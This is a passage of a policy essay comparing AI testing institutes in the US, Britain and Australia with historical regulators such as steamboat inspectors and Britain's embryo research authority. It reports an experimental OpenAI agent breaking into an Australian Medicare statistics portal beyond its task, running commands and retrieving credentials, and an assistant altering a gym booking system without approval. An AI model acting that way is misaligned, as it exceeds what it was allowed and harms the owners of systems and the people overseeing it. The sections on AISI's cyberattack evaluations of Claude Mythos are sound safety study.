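The centre would also need managers and support staff, and IFP allows roughly one for every six to ten technical employees. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, then increases that subtotal by 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. With 15 to 25 support staff, the total comes to between $74 million and $79 million. IFP's own estimate is "up to $84 million", which at the same rates would pay for about 184 people. The difference may be due to extra leadership and briefing posts.

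IFP calls the $84 million version an equipped centre. It also describes a limited one costing $26 million, enough for about 57 people at the same rates. The limited centre could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and could send a small team to international standards meetings. It could do little to guide intelligence collection on foreign AI or to contribute to a planned network through which banks, utilities and other critical industries would warn each other about AI-enabled attacks. The equipped centre could do all of this and test more models more often.

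Trump's request is close to IFP's limited version. At IFP's cost per person, the $11 million base pays for about 24 people, and the 34 new posts would bring the total to 58.

The result depends most on the number of staff, since each extra post adds around $456,000, including overheads, contracts and computing. Nearly half of the 148 posts are for developing evaluations and standards. IFP expects this work to shrink after a few years, because a finished test can run for a long time before it needs a major update, which frees its developers for other work. That seems optimistic, given how much the models tested by AISI improved in its first three years. If tests go out of date that quickly, the centre will have to keep its developers updating them.

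The estimate is also sensitive to pay. IFP uses one rate for all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, who would need salaries above the ordinary federal limit. If the average employee cost 20 per cent more, the equipped centre would need about $101 million.

The computing allowance of less than $6 million may also be too low. IFP itself explains that finding out what a model can do takes repeated experiments with different tools and set-ups. AISI's budget is a poor guide to computing costs because it doesn't cover all the computing AISI uses. If the centre needed four times as much computing, the total would again pass $100 million.

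IFP favours a larger centre and signed the April letter asking Congress for more money. It points out that $84 million would buy a single F-35 jet, and that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. These comparisons show that the country can afford the centre, but not how much good it would do. IFP also checked its staffing estimates against AISI and similar organisations, so its total being "on par" with theirs is hardly independent evidence that the total is right. The model is best read as an itemised estimate of what the Action Plan's tasks would cost. Watney's proposal of about $84 million a year matches its upper figure.

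Hiring may limit the centre's growth more than money does. At IFP's rates, the centre's $15 million pays for about 33 people, so it would have to grow more than fivefold to be fully equipped. IFP argues that research on hidden backdoors, for example, could employ many more people before returns diminished. IFP may be right about the amount of useful work, but the centre would still have to recruit people to do it, and in 2026 it could not keep a director.

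Besides a foundation that could accept private donations, IFP suggests several ways to find money if Congress doesn't act. The most important is to move funds within NIST. IFP puts NIST's laboratory account at about $1.1 billion, 70 per cent of it flexible. From Gates and Szakal's figures, there seems to be less to move, since only $843.9 million of the 2026 account went to the laboratories and the rest went to projects chosen by members of Congress. Any transfer would also take money from other technical work at NIST, probably at the same time as the cuts Trump had proposed.

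### A year of upheaval

The centre struggled to keep a director in 2026, a problem that had little to do with the size of its budget. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and dismissed him within days. Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. An official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, the centre had already gone three months without a long-term head when he left. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent one within weeks, but they had not done so by 8 November.

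In September 2025 and May 2026, the centre published evaluations that described security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared the models with American ones. In June 2026, the press reported that the centre had been told to stop publishing test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre resume publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that companies and outside researchers build on the centre's published work, and that its reports on DeepSeek help American firms avoid unsafe models.

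A serious argument for secrecy was that detailed results on how well a model breaks into computers could help an attacker choose which model to use. On 2 June Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring these abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a large role but wanted the centre to work alongside it. The reported ban conflicted with the president's budget request, which two months earlier had sought $5 million for work that included publishing evaluations.

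In October the White House planned to take closer control of the centre by moving three of its senior officials into the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had apparently invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier, around the time it lost its first director of the year. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. These accounts all rest on unnamed sources, and they differ on whether staff would move or only report to someone new.

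Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the White House would politicise the centre and that officials might tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. A testing body is useful partly because people believe its results, including those inconvenient to the government. Because the centre had stopped publishing, outsiders could do little to check whether the critics were right.

Others thought that being closer to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the change. That is plausible, because a warning that has to pass through NIST and then the department may reach the president late or not at all. AISI benefits from a similarly direct route to Downing Street, so closeness to a national leader need not ruin a technical body. But AISI kept its own directors and went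 on publishing, which let Parliament and the press compare what the prime minister said with at least some of what the testers had found.

By early November, the extra influence had not brought more funding. There was also a practical drawback. If the centre employs about 33 people, as IFP's rates suggest, three senior officials make up about a tenth of its staff and probably hold much of its experience.

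The White House's arrangements may not last either. In October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A future president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it, and the centre would then need another backer.

### Why AISI was more stable

The lack of a founding statute does not explain the difference between the two countries, because AISI has none either. A statute might still have reduced the American centre's problems. Congress created the post of NIST director by law, and the Senate had confirmed Raman in May, so someone could take charge when Fall left. A statute that only set the centre's name, functions and maximum budget would not have stopped the White House from silencing it or moving its staff. To prevent that, Congress would have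 to include a duty to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details, and some protection for the director.

Budget size explains a little more. A centre with 184 people could lose three of its leaders and carry on, and a larger budget would have made the director's job more attractive. But money would not have prevented the dismissal in April or the silence that began in June. AISI's large budget also comes partly from the political support it has had from the start.

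Political sponsorship fits the evidence best, although the US centre had plenty of powerful people interested in it. Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross all helped run it, and the NSA gained authority over a closely related kind of testing. They disagreed about whether the centre should be a public source of measurements or a confidential adviser on national security. Congress was friendlier, as the unanimous committee vote and Budd's letter show, but it does not manage the centre and had not yet given it the money the president requested. In Britain, a prime minister with a majority can largely decide both the budget and the mission, and all three prime ministers wanted roughly the same thing from AISI.

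This is a comparison of only two bodies, in countries with very different constitutions, so it cannot separate the three explanations cleanly.

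## Two AI security incidents of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic declined to release it to the public. In June an experimental OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and the Australian government found out in September. In both cases somebody had to detect the danger, understand it, warn others, repair weak systems and decide what to change.

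Following the events through those stages can show which body acted, which one waited and where information stopped, but not how much faster a bigger AI institute or a better-run civil service would have been, because there is no otherwise identical country without an AI institute to compare Britain with. Both events were also fairly mild and concerned computer security, a field in which governments already had agencies, procedures and decades of practice, so an AI emergency in biology might go quite differently.

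### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic itself detected the danger. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the company discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before the announcement on 7 April. It then gave the model to a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important software before other companies built similar models.

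Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden marker. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test single skills, so AISI also built a simulated company network for models to take over. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

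The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at the limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

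AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved faster than the revised estimate.

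Better hiring or purchasing across the civil service would not have produced this knowledge by itself. AISI had been building harder and harder cyber tests since 2023, and without them it would have had little to compare Mythos with. But its advice to organisations was ordinary. It recommended installing security updates, controlling access, configuring systems properly and keeping good logs. For help, it referred readers to a National Cyber Security Centre scheme against common online threats, "whether those threats are AI assisted or not".

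### Warning the banks, and everyone else

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. They had summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, among others. Canada's central bank met the country's major banks that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. None of these authorities is an AI body, but they could act quickly because they already dealt with the banks and had the standing to call a meeting at short notice. It also helped that many of the American executives were in Washington for another event.

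This is good evidence that ordinary institutions can pass on a warning about a new technology, but they still depended on someone else to tell them what it could do. The Treasury was negotiating for access to Mythos two weeks later, so it probably relied on Anthropic's account when it called the meeting. It also warned some of the firms best able to protect themselves, and JPMorgan already had the model. AISI's results pointed to a danger for small, weakly defended networks, which are more typical of a rural hospital than of Goldman Sachs.

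Smaller American organisations might turn for help to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which shares warnings across industries and scans systems for weaknesses. On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, CISA still had no access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The National Security Agency was using the model, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

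CISA, the agency that helps everyone else, did not have the model, while the AI testers did. This is weak evidence for general competence, because CISA is also a specialist body, for cyber security instead of AI. Its decline is better evidence about whether specialist bodies last. Congress established CISA by statute in 2018, which gives it more legal protection than either AISI or the American testing centre has, and it still lost a third of its staff. For the same fiscal year as his proposed cut to CISA, Trump requested about $16 million to expand the testing centre. If Congress agreed to both, the government would know more about dangerous models but have far fewer people to help their victims.

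CISA's shortage of staff may have mattered more than its lack of access to Mythos. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, and Axios could not establish whether the upheaval at CISA had delayed its access. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that in May, Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix long-neglected basics. If that advice was right, CISA could have done much of its job with the briefing and enough people to act on it.

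Cuts also reached officials who do not work on AI. In a June letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was reducing the number of bank examiners and narrowing their powers to act on weak cyber security. She cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent. Warren opposes the administration's banking policy generally, and the letter gives no example of a bank that became less safe. Still, a 30 per cent cut is close to the one at CISA, so in this case general capacity was hardly more durable than specialist capacity.

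### Fixing the software

Within weeks, organisations with access to Mythos had found "many thousands" of flaws that they estimated to be serious, sometimes double what they would normally find in a year, according to Anthropic's Logan Graham, quoted by The Decoder. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them and involves many more people. The software's maker has to write a correction, and then every user has to install it, preferably after checking that it doesn't break something else. Graham's figures count flaws found, so they are a poor guide to how many British or American organisations had fixed them.

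The delay is partly a management problem. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warned that attackers might use AI to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack within hours. It advised boards to accept that public-facing services would sometimes go offline briefly for urgent repairs, and to make a named executive responsible for the risk. An AI expert can explain why this is necessary, but only the people who run a hospital or a tax office can decide that its website may go down during working hours.

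In October, Australian agencies took several government websites down for urgent repairs after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In Britain, Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences in late November, more than seven months after Mythos appeared and only after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Two episodes can't establish a general rate of repair, but in both the urgent work came after a specific threat had emerged.

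More warnings will not necessarily help organisations that are already behind on their repairs. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months, as iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* reported. The Australian Signals Directorate alone issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026).

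The same doubt applies to the £70 million centre that the British government announced in October. Its AI-driven search for security flaws could be very useful to organisations that could never afford their own. But the Mythos partners found flaws faster than they ever had before, so finding them may no longer be the main constraint. The centre will do more good if some of its money pays for people to help councils and hospitals fix the flaws.

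### The breach in Australia

The Australian breach happened while OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and the model had trouble finding the figure. On 19 June it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the national health insurance scheme. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI had not authorised any of this, and found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

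The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, before it turned to Services Australia. This is the closest thing to a comparison in either incident, because the two agencies belonged to the same government, faced the same agent, and had equal access to whatever AI expertise Canberra had. The outcomes probably differed because of the security of the two systems. One pair of agencies is weak evidence, and the agent may not have tried equally hard at both, but the comparison suggests that ordinary access controls can determine whether an AI incident happens at all.

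The government learned of the breach from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | OpenAI's agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
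| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach only because a July incident involving another company, Hugging Face, led it to review billions of earlier test and training runs. It then took another four weeks to tell Australia, which it did by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, but its staff checked that inbox once a day, and the email waited almost 36 hours. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* web page directs people who want to report a cyberattack to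 the Australian Signals Directorate instead. If OpenAI used the inbox for that page, it reported a breach to an address meant for reports of security weaknesses.

A duty to report within 24 hours, like the one Britain plans for IT providers, could have shortened the delay by about four weeks if it had covered AI developers. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by Services Australia, could have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI didn't know about the incident either. Perfect handling of the email inside government would have saved at most nine days, so poor administration in Canberra explains only about a tenth of the delay.

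### Nine days inside the government

Those nine days are nevertheless the best evidence in this case about transfer. The technical response was reasonably good. Services Australia's security team started investigating and strengthening its systems on the Monday after it found the email, and confirmed the flaw the next day. It could do this without experts on frontier models, because a website flaw is much the same problem whether a person or an AI found it.

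The team also had good reason not to rely on OpenAI's description. OpenAI reported in its email that it had no evidence the model had reached credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to systems). By late September, its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email alone might have left the stolen credentials in use. Checking such a claim takes competent investigators and good logs more than knowledge of AI.

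The government was less effective at working out what the breach meant. The official account, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the government's procedures "well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity". However, nobody had designed them to recognise an incident in which a company's model broke in without being told to. Officials were unsure how new this was, so they did not consider the wider policy consequences early on.

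Australia's AI Safety Institute might have settled that question in an afternoon, but it was among the bodies that heard nothing for nine days. On 11 August, a month before OpenAI's email, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had published a warning about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without its user's approval. The government had people who understood this kind of failure but no reliable way of getting the email to them, and a larger AI institute would have waited just as long.

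The Australian National Audit Office had already judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. In 2024 it made ten recommendations to the agency, which accepted them all. The auditors were mainly concerned with whether services could continue after a major attack, and did not specifically predict that an email would go unread. Even so, the case shows that an agency can know about a general weakness and agree to a remedy, yet still be unprepared for an unexpected problem.

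### What Australia changed

The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it. OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new safeguards, according to *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White).

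Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the response at this stage, taking part in the rapid review with the Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia and other bodies (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Some agencies therefore helped write a review of their own conduct. The review described OpenAI's disclosure as inadequate but criticised the government's part less harshly, so it is more likely to understate the government's failures than to exaggerate them.

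On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which included considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. It also announced a new AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that failed to report cyber incidents quickly or refused independent checks of their models by Australia's AI Safety Institute. Legislation is due in 2027 and, if passed, would give Australia's specialists legal backing that AISI still lacked in early December.

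Much of the review's other advice had little to do with specialist AI bodies. It told agencies to replace old technology, take systems off the public internet where possible, share information faster and rewrite their crisis plans for other hazards as well as cyberattacks. It also modified the advice Home Affairs had given in May, finding that security basics were still essential but that agencies should make more use of AI in their defences.

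The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would test models and investigate incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" said its chief executive, Prins Ralson. The review's suggestions included secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies. These could bring in knowledge quickly, but the companies would then be paying some of the people who taught the government to judge them.

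## Steamboat inspectors and Britain's embryo research regulator

The AI institutes are too young to show whether a specialist body can last, but two older regulators lasted for decades. The American steamboat inspection service ran from 1852 until well into the twentieth century. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991. Both dealt with technologies that frightened the public, and both can be roughly compared with the weaker arrangements they replaced.

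### Why boilers exploded

Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks because the boilers ran low on water there, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). The boilers were iron cylinders, up to 32 feet long, with a fire at one end. The pumps that supplied their water ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at the dock so they could leave quickly. The water level then fell, and the iron it no longer covered overheated and weakened.

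In the 1820s even scientists disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then blew up. Others thought cold water turned instantly into high-pressure steam when it touched hot metal. In 1830 the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, about $1,500 to find out. It was the first time the federal government had paid for private research.

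Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the investigators built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, and blew up others in an abandoned quarry. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that a slow build-up of steam could be as deadly as a sudden one. A second team measured how heat weakened iron and copper.

The Institute reported in 1836 and attached a draft law. The draft would have required builders to use approved metals of a minimum thickness, and inspectors to test each boiler at three times its normal pressure. The Senate passed a steamboat bill in early 1838, but the House acted only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April, killing about 150 people by one count. Even then, Congress left out almost all of the Institute's technical advice, according to legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's *Administration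 and "The Democracy"* (2008). The government made little use of this good expertise for 16 years, although it had cost little to obtain.

### Judges and juries as safety regulators

The law of 1838 relied on institutions that already existed. A steamboat owner asked a federal judge to appoint somebody "competent" to inspect the boat, and paid that person five dollars for the hull and five for the boilers. The law did not define competence and required only that the inspector find the boilers fit for use. Otherwise Congress relied on the courts. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could be tried for manslaughter, and in a lawsuit a boiler explosion was itself evidence of negligence.

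Ten years later the commissioner of patents, Edmund Burke, surveyed customs officials and others about the results. Judges often lived far from the ports and did not know the applicants. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and boilers, so a captain could pick the inspector who knew least about the boat's weak point. Inspectors competed for the fees, and a boat that passed through several districts could be inspected in the most lenient one. Prosecutors had brought only 18 cases in a decade and won nine. Six of those convicted had all or part of their penalties cancelled.

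One of the law's few technical rules may have caused explosions. It required crews to let off steam by opening the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, but opening the valve by hand could set off an explosion in some conditions. No agency had the authority to change the rule.

This is fairly direct evidence against leaving a new technology to general institutions. Judges, juries and customs officers were doing their usual jobs, and none could tell a sound boiler from a bad one. Still, American government was weak at the time, and each new president handed out federal jobs to supporters. A professional civil service might have written better instructions even without boiler experts.

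### The inspectors of 1852

In 1852 Congress replaced most of this with a specialist body. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, each responsible for a district. Separate local inspectors under them examined hulls and boilers. Inspectors received fixed salaries and the fees went to the Treasury, so an inspector no longer earned more by being lenient. An owner whose boat failed inspection in one district could not get the decision changed in another.

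The inspectors tested every boiler once a year by pumping it full of water to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots and heard complaints against them. If they refused or withdrew a licence, they had to give written reasons, and the engineer or pilot could appeal to the supervising inspector.

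Several of the first supervisors knew the trade. John Shallcross, the board's first president, had captained steamboats and inspected hulls for insurers, and Benjamin Crawford of Pittsburgh called himself a "practical steam engineer". The board met within two months of the Senate's first confirmations and had rules for pilots and local inspectors in place before the law took effect on 1 January 1853. It kept revising the rules as accident reports came in. It also tested inventors' safety devices, though it had to ask the Treasury for money to run experiments.

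Mashaw credits the law's success more to this permanent staff with power to make rules than to the law's technical standards. French regulations in force since 1823 were more advanced, and Congress had halved the Institute's recommended test pressure for no apparent scientific reason. But the inspectors could fill the gaps in the law, which the judges of 1838 could not do.

### Did the inspectors save lives?

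The Treasury's figures may overstate how far deaths fell after the law. The Treasury reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it, a fall of 80 per cent, but the first number came from newspapers and the second from inspectors. In the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If they exaggerated as much before the law, the true fall was about 60 per cent.

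The historian John Burke told the standard story in his 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power". In his account, an unregulated industry failed to protect its passengers, and public outrage, with help from scientists, overcame the country's dislike of federal interference. Langlois and colleagues tested part of that story by compiling better records of explosions on the western rivers and comparing them with traffic. Multiplying their accident rates by their estimates of the distance passengers and crew travelled gives these totals.

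| Period | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 45 | 22.6 | 437 | 220 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 10.0 | 316 | 81 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 8.1 | 899 | 106 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 2.3 | 232 | 19 |

The explosion rate more than halved after the law of 1838 too, although almost everyone agreed that the law had failed. Travel was becoming safer anyway because builders used better iron in boilers, glass gauges let engineers see the water level, and a new "doctor pump" kept feeding the boilers while the boat was docked. Each boat also had fewer owners, which probably gave them more reason to supervise the crew. Simply comparing explosion rates before and after the law would attribute the effects of all these changes to it.

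Langlois and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the laws' effects from the trend, allowing for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than the model would predict without it. They also tested 1848 and 1850 as false dates for the 1852 law and found no significant effect at either.

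The doctor pump is the most plausible rival explanation, because it came into wide use in the years just before 1852. But an improvement that spread over several years does not easily explain why explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853. The inspectors probably deserve much of the credit for that drop.

Their advantage seems to have shrunk with time. The same researchers projected the explosion rate that would have followed from the earlier trend. The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 and 42 per cent below it in 1860, so the law may have brought forward improvements that the industry would eventually have made without it. Over the eight years there were 47 explosions, compared with about 130 in the projection. Even a temporary reduction of that size would have saved hundreds of lives, though the paper is a first draft and the projection becomes less reliable the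 further it extends.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their model does not test this. The Institute's report appeared in a journal, and the government printed only 500 copies of it. Few people working on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when Edmund Burke's report reprinted long extracts in 10,000 copies. The knowledge and the inspectors reached the rivers within four years of each other, and each probably made the other more useful.

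### Gaps in the inspectors' reach

The inspectors had no power over ferries, tugs and canal boats. An engineer who had lobbied for the law wrote in *The New Steamboat Law* (Scientific American, August 1853) that its drafters had wanted to cover these boats, but feared that opposition from Cornelius Vanderbilt and others would defeat the whole bill. The engineer also complained that the new administration had already removed some of the best supervising inspectors and appointed people who knew nothing about steam. This was one campaigner's view, but it suggests that a statute could protect the service without preventing the removal of its experts. The board asked Congress year after year to close gaps in the law, but by 1860 Congress had passed none of its main proposals.

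The service's technical judgement was also not always good. Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) presents the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced on steamboats, as a failure of scientific technology that working engineers resisted.

The worst failure came on 27 April 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi while carrying Union soldiers home from Confederate prison camps. ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History* puts the deaths at between 1,500 and 1,900, roughly three times the number killed by boiler explosions on the western rivers in the previous eight peacetime years of inspection. Design World attributes the disaster to overloading and low water in the boilers. The 1852 law had set standards for boilers and required inspectors to certify how many passengers a boat could carry, although Design World says there were no uniform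 standards at the time. The *Sultana* was certified for 376 passengers and carried more than 2,000. Army officers and the boat's captain had ignored this limit, and the inspectors had no one at the dock to stop them.

### Britain licenses embryo research

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos in a laboratory, but no British law governed what they did with them. The government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. The committee's 1984 report recommended a statutory licensing authority and a limit on embryo research of 14 days after fertilisation, just before the first trace of the future spine appears. Warnock wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days. Some committee members opposed all research on embryos.

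Legislation took six more years. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It inspected clinics, published guidelines and approved research projects, but had no legal power to penalise clinics that ignored it. AISI is in a similar position today, since developers can refuse it access. The voluntary body nevertheless gave Parliament a working model to copy. Scientists had a strong reason to cooperate, because in 1985 MPs had voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research. The bill ran out of time, but a ban remained a threat.

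Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the HFEA took over the following year. It is a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without an HFEA licence. The HFEA inspects clinics, sets conditions on licences, and can suspend or withdraw them. Researchers must show that their project serves one of the purposes listed in the Act and that it needs human embryos. The HFEA cannot license anything the Act forbids, such as keeping an embryo beyond 14 days.

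The Act bars doctors and embryo researchers from serving as chair or deputy chair, and more than half of the other members must also come from outside those professions. Warnock's committee believed the public would not trust scientists to regulate themselves. The lay majority relies on scientific advisers and specialist inspectors for technical judgements, and decides what the advice means for patients and the public.

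Most of the HFEA's money comes from clinics, which pay a fee for each treatment, so its income grows with the amount of treatment it regulates. In the late 2010s the fee was £80 for a cycle of IVF, a small addition to a bill of several thousand pounds. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 were also paid through fees, with terrible results, but British clinics cannot choose a more lenient regulator.

### A new question: mitochondrial donation

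Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a few genes of their own. Children inherit these genes from their mothers, and faults in them can cause severe, incurable disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the main genetic material from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, before or just after fertilisation. The child inherits a small amount of DNA from the donor, and a girl can pass it on to her own children.

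The Act did not allow doctors to use such eggs in treatment, but a 2008 amendment let ministers permit it through regulations if Parliament approved. In 2011 the government asked the HFEA whether the technique was safe. The HFEA convened a panel of outside scientists, which found no evidence that the technique was unsafe but asked for more experiments. The panel updated its findings in 2013 and 2014. The HFEA also ran a public consultation and told ministers in 2013 that there was broad support for allowing treatment.

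MPs approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, but the HFEA did not license a clinic at once. Laboratory studies had shown that a few faulty mitochondria could travel with the mother's genetic material and sometimes multiply, so the panel carried out a fourth review. In 2016 the panel recommended cautious use, only for patients at high risk who had no suitable alternative. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and decided to approve each patient separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight healthy babies.

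The HFEA handled this question well, although it had few experts of its own on mitochondria. Its permanent staff knew whom to ask, and could turn a scientific finding into licence conditions and check that the clinic met them. This is a good example of skills transferring within one field, but it gives little evidence about whether the HFEA could help with a crisis in another.

### Too slow and too powerful?

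Six years passed between the first safety review and the first licence, and for a woman in her late thirties that could mean losing the chance to have a child. In 2016 an American doctor announced the birth of a baby after a similar procedure in Mexico, where no comparable regulator could block it. Researchers had also complained of delay over embryos that combined human genetic material with animal eggs. In November 2006 two British teams applied to create them, and they received licences in January 2008, after the HFEA had paused to consult the public.

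The HFEA can be much quicker when the law already covers a question. In September 2015 the biologist Kathy Niakan asked to edit the genes of human embryos for research, and the HFEA agreed the following February. The mitochondrial decision took years mainly because the evidence was incomplete and Parliament had to change the rules. Opponents of the mitochondrial technique still thought the decision came too fast, since any harm might not appear until the children grew up.

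Other critics accused the HFEA of overreach. In 2002 it refused to let the Whitaker family select an embryo whose tissue would match their sick son, although it had allowed another family to do so. The Whitakers went to Chicago for treatment, and the HFEA relaxed its policy two years later. In 2007 it obtained warrants to search two London clinics run by the fertility doctor Mohamed Taranissi, but the High Court later declared the warrants unlawful. The ruling supports the critics, but it also shows that courts could correct the regulator. A divided Commons committee had argued in 2005 that elected politicians should make more of the ethical decisions. Politicians did decide the mitochondrial case, but this delayed it by several years.

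The most serious threat to the HFEA came in July 2010, when the new coalition government announced plans to cut the number of public bodies. It proposed to give the HFEA's work on clinics to the Care Quality Commission, the general inspector of hospitals and care homes, and its research licensing to a new health research body. The choice was almost entirely between specialist and general administration.

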